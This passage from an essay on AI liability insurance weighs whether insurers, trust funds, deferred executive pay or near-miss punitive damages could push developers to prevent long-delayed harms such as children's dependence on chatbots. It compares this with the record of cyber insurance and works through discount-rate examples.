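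The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of the article, gives examples. Car insurers often cut premiums by 20 percent for owners who installed Lojack, a transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. An owner has no reason to pay for that benefit, but an insurer with many customers does. Insurers also fund an institute that crash-tests new cars. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that experience rating, which insurers have long used in workers' compensation, made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

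Trout also cites a more recent study of US drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer after they signed up.

In some studies, insurance against small, frequent pollution did more harm than good, while insurance against catastrophic spills and leaks seemed to make companies more careful. Trout therefore thinks insurance is most promising for AI catastrophes that injure outsiders, because developers racing for market share have the least reason to prevent those on their own.

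Insurers can also sometimes price a rare disaster without much data. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, when the latest government report put it at one in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. But they were estimating the chance of a sudden accident that everyone would know about at once.

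### The record of cyber insurance

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are the best-known skeptics. According to Trout's 2025 article, they accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but think competition discourages them from doing so. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a competitor can offer that customer a lower premium the next year and benefit from the reduced risk.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, took their main evidence from cyber insurance. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and reward companies for using them.

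Cyber insurance has grown into what Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, call a thriving business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that it did little to make computer systems more secure. Insurers mostly rely on long questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it forgot to switch it on for some old accounts.

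Most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spends more on security saves little on premiums. Insurers also failed to predict a surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have since learned to scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on a few measures that everyone must adopt. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* partly credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout also points out that cyber cover has been profitable. Even in 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, losses were only 32.4 percent of premiums. Trout attributes the later jump in losses to the Covid-19 pandemic.

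But the pandemic can't explain the claims from 2019, and profits show only that insurers charged enough overall, which Schwarcz and Wolff don't dispute. CSIS similarly says that the cyber market matured without ever developing the means to verify customers' security. Schwarcz and Wolff seem right about the first two decades of cyber insurance, but Trout could still be right about the next two if continuous scanning works as well as insurers hope.

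Trout's better reply for AI is that even a crude premium can reduce harm. If the premium rises with the number of users, a developer has a reason to release its product more slowly, which exposes fewer people to any hidden danger. But a chatbot designed to avoid emotional dependence would cost as much to insure as one designed to encourage it, if both had the same number of users.

### When hiding evidence is cheaper than safety

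An insurer can also save money by making lawsuits harder to win. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes don't want investigators to record what went wrong, because a plaintiff might use the findings in court. Without a record, the company can't learn from the findings either. Trout agrees that this happens.

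Insurers would probably be more tempted to limit the evidence of harm when the harm surfaces late. An insurer that might owe money in 2052 could ask a chatbot developer to fund a ten-year study of its youngest users, or it could encourage the developer to delete their conversations as soon as the law allows. Deletion is much cheaper, and a study might even make the developer easier to sue by undermining a state-of-the-art defence.

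Trout thinks strict liability would help, because a developer liable without fault gains less from hiding its mistakes. Both sides also want more disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff praise a 2025 California law that makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. To help with late claims, such a law would also have to make companies keep the underlying records for decades.

### What 25 years does to an insurer's tools

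Experience rating would come too late. A developer whose chatbot slowly harmed children might even get a discount for its clean record.

Deductibles have a similar weakness. A $50 million deductible should make a developer more careful, but not if its owners expect the company to be gone before anyone sues. Trout cites the economists Timothy Swanson and Robin Mason on this point.

Delay can also make the insurer careless. An underwriter who sells a policy in 2027 may have changed jobs by 2032 and retired by 2052. If the underwriter's bonus depends on this year's sales, a low price can raise the bonus and leave the losses to a successor. The insurance scholar Christopher Parsons described this problem in 2003. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo that applies his work to AI, reports that he thought such distortions were worst where claims arrive late and insurers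 have little information.

A regulator's one-year test could require no capital for a claim 25 years away, so it might not stop insurers from underpricing that claim. Trout thinks that insurance regulation limits underwriters' short-term thinking fairly well, and that may be true of car insurance, where losses soon show when a price was too low.

A developer's owners can also take the profits before the claims arrive, which economists call looting. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year for ten years from a product that is certain to cause $5 billion of injuries by year 25. If the company kept the profits and earned 3 percent interest, it would have about $3.6 billion by then, so the product does more damage than it earns. But if the owners pay themselves the profits each year, they collect $2 billion and leave the company with no money to compensate the victims.

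US creditors can sometimes recover money that a company paid out when it couldn't cover its debts, but they usually have about four years to do so, which is far too short for a claim in 2052.

Fast-growing AI developers tend to reinvest their money, so large dividends may not be the main worry yet. Owners can also escape a late loss by selling their shares. A sale takes no money out of the company, but whoever holds the shares in 2052 bears the loss. Owners who sell in 2028 lose money for their carelessness only if buyers suspect the danger and offer less.

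### Rich today, perhaps gone by 2052

Trout expected to find that many AI developers were judgment-proof and was surprised by the results. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid $20 billion in damages. Several start-ups probably couldn't have, and OpenAI's position was unclear. Trout placed Anthropic among the start-ups but considered it the most likely of them to be able to raise the money. Anthropic now has about $131 billion on hand, which shows how quickly a developer's ability to pay can change.

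Trout concluded that competition and overconfidence were bigger problems than a lack of assets. Trout guessed that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

This seems reasonable for an accident next year, but much less so for a claim in 2052. A company with a 2 percent chance of failing each year has about a 40 percent chance of failing within 25 years. Johns-Manville, once the leading asbestos defendant, went bankrupt.

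Trout accepts that insurers have trouble with late claims. Insurers are least able to push developers to be careful about this kind of risk, which is where developers most need outside pressure.

### A $40 million safety measure

Suppose a developer could spend $40 million redesigning a companion chatbot so that children are less likely to become dependent on it. The redesign would cut the chance of a $5 billion claim in year 25 from 5 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is $200 million, but the developer has to wait 25 years for it.

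If the developer discounts future money at 12 percent a year, that saving is worth only about $12 million today, so it won't spend the $40 million on the redesign. At 3 percent, the saving is worth about $96 million, well above the cost of the redesign. Without insurance, the developer would go ahead only if its discount rate were below about 6.6 percent.

A 12 percent discount rate, which may seem high for a legal claim, can also reflect the chance that the company won't be around to pay. A developer that discounts at 3 percent and has an 8 percent chance of going out of business each year would also value the saving at about $12 million.

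An insurer that must pay in 2052 should use a lower discount rate, because it holds fairly safe investments to cover its promises. If it covered the whole claim and could verify the redesign, it could cut today's premium by up to $96 million. The developer would then gain by spending the $40 million on the redesign.

Most policies wouldn't cover the whole claim, though. In the table, the assumed discount rates are 3 percent for the insurer and 12 percent for the developer, and the developer pays whatever exceeds the policy limit.

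| Policy limit | Cut in today's premium | Value today of the developer's own saving | Total | Does the developer pay for the redesign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | $11.8 million | $11.8 million | No |
| $1 billion | $19.1 million | $9.4 million | $28.5 million | No |
| $2 billion | $38.2 million | $7.1 million | $45.3 million | Yes |
| $5 billion | $95.5 million | None | $95.5 million | Yes |

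The redesign becomes worthwhile once the coverage limit reaches about $1.7 billion. Trout's proposed insurance mandate, with limits of about $2 billion or more, would be just enough to justify it. Trout expects that without a special insurer, the market would offer at most a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Insurers would probably refuse to provide much more than $500 million.

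Whatever the limit, an insurer selling one year of claims-made cover in 2027 would have no reason to reward the redesign.

If the insurer can't verify the redesign, insurance could make the developer less careful. Suppose a simpler version cost $10 million and reduced the risk by the same amount. An uninsured developer would pay for it, because it would save the developer $11.8 million. With $1 billion of cover and no discount for the redesign, the saving falls to $9.4 million, so the developer would leave the chatbot unchanged. This is ordinary moral hazard, and the doubters should expect it if AI insurers price cover as crudely as cyber insurers did.

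### Safety tests and prepaid funds

An insurer doesn't have to wait for claims if it can base premiums on safety tests. Trout notes that testers can attack a live AI model cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. If a test showed that a model helps people plan a chemical attack, fixing the problem would protect both the immediate victims and those who would have developed cancer decades later.

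For a slow psychological injury, the insurer would need an early sign that predicts it. For example, it could count the children who use a chatbot for more than four hours a day and raise the premium if the number grew. But nobody knows whether heavy use at age nine causes a disorder at thirty. A developer might also cut the hours the insurer counts without making the chatbot less harmful.

Insurers would need access to the developer's usage data and internal tests too. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and customers to press for quick, unobtrusive checks, as they have in cyber insurance. If insurers gave in, according to the memo on mandatory cover, two developers might be put in the same price tier although only one had tested its models thoroughly, and the careful one would be subsidizing the other.

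A prepaid trust fund would stop owners from taking the money out. To have $5 billion ready in year 25, a developer would have to deposit about $2.4 billion today at 3 percent interest. If nobody sued, the trust would return the money.

The fund would help victims but do surprisingly little for safety. The redesign makes the developer four percentage points more likely to get its $5 billion back, but because the refund is 25 years away, that improvement is worth only about $12 million today at a 12 percent discount rate.

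The trust could instead ask for a smaller, nonrefundable deposit equal to the present value of the expected damage. The deposit would be about $119 million with a 5 percent chance of a claim and $24 million with a 1 percent chance, so a developer that paid for the redesign would immediately save $95 million on the deposit. But even the larger deposit would grow to only $250 million by year 25, so the trust could pay a $5 billion claim only if it pooled money from many independent risks. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a claim and check the redesign, just as an insurer would.

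### Executives who have to wait for their pay

Managers often hold their jobs for only a few years, which gives them little reason to prevent a disaster decades later. A developer could hold back part of its managers' pay and cancel it if serious harm came to light. Bank regulators in Britain and the EU already make banks defer some bonuses for several years.

Deferring pay for 25 years would have the same discounting problem. Suppose an executive has $10 million in a locked account that grows to about $21 million by year 25, and loses it all if the $5 billion claim arrives. If the executive discounts at 12 percent, cutting the chance of the claim by four percentage points is worth about $49,000 to them today, which would lead few people to push for a $40 million budget.

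Deferred pay would work better with a shorter wait and a condition that someone can check by the end of it. An executive might lose the money if an independent review in year five found that the company had ignored internal warnings or deleted test results. The reviewers would need access to the company's records, but they wouldn't have to know whether the children would ever fall ill. The same rule could apply to the underwriters who set the price.

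### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the catastrophe bond proposal, has suggested using the courts to make developers pay sooner. If an AI system causes a modest injury in a way that could easily have led to a disaster, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that didn't happen. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either.

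In the example, leaving out the redesign adds about $96 million of expected late harm in today's money. Suppose the same flaw also leads to four lawsuits over injuries that appear quickly. If each court added $24 million to its judgment, the developer would face the full $96 million. Even if the judgments took three years and the developer discounted them at 12 percent, the added cost would be about $68 million today. The developer would pay for the redesign to avoid that cost.

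Current US law makes awards like this difficult. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the injury. If the compensation for each early injury were $1 million, an extra $24 million would probably be too much. But California and some other states don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so the developer would have to pay the penalty from its own money, which would make it a stronger incentive.

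A court would also need a lot of evidence about a disaster that hadn't happened. It would have to find that the early injury and the disaster shared a cause, estimate the disaster's chance and cost, and guess how many similar lawsuits would follow. If it expected four lawsuits and there were forty, developers would pay ten times too much in total.

Software defects might suit this approach. If a flaw in AI-written code gave one patient the wrong dose in 2029, engineers could work out how many more people it would have harmed if nobody had noticed. A child who became dependent on a chatbot that year would be a harder case, because the court would have to rely on a forecast of adult illness that nobody could check until the 2040s. A harm nobody had imagined might also cause early injuries, but no court would recognize them as near misses.
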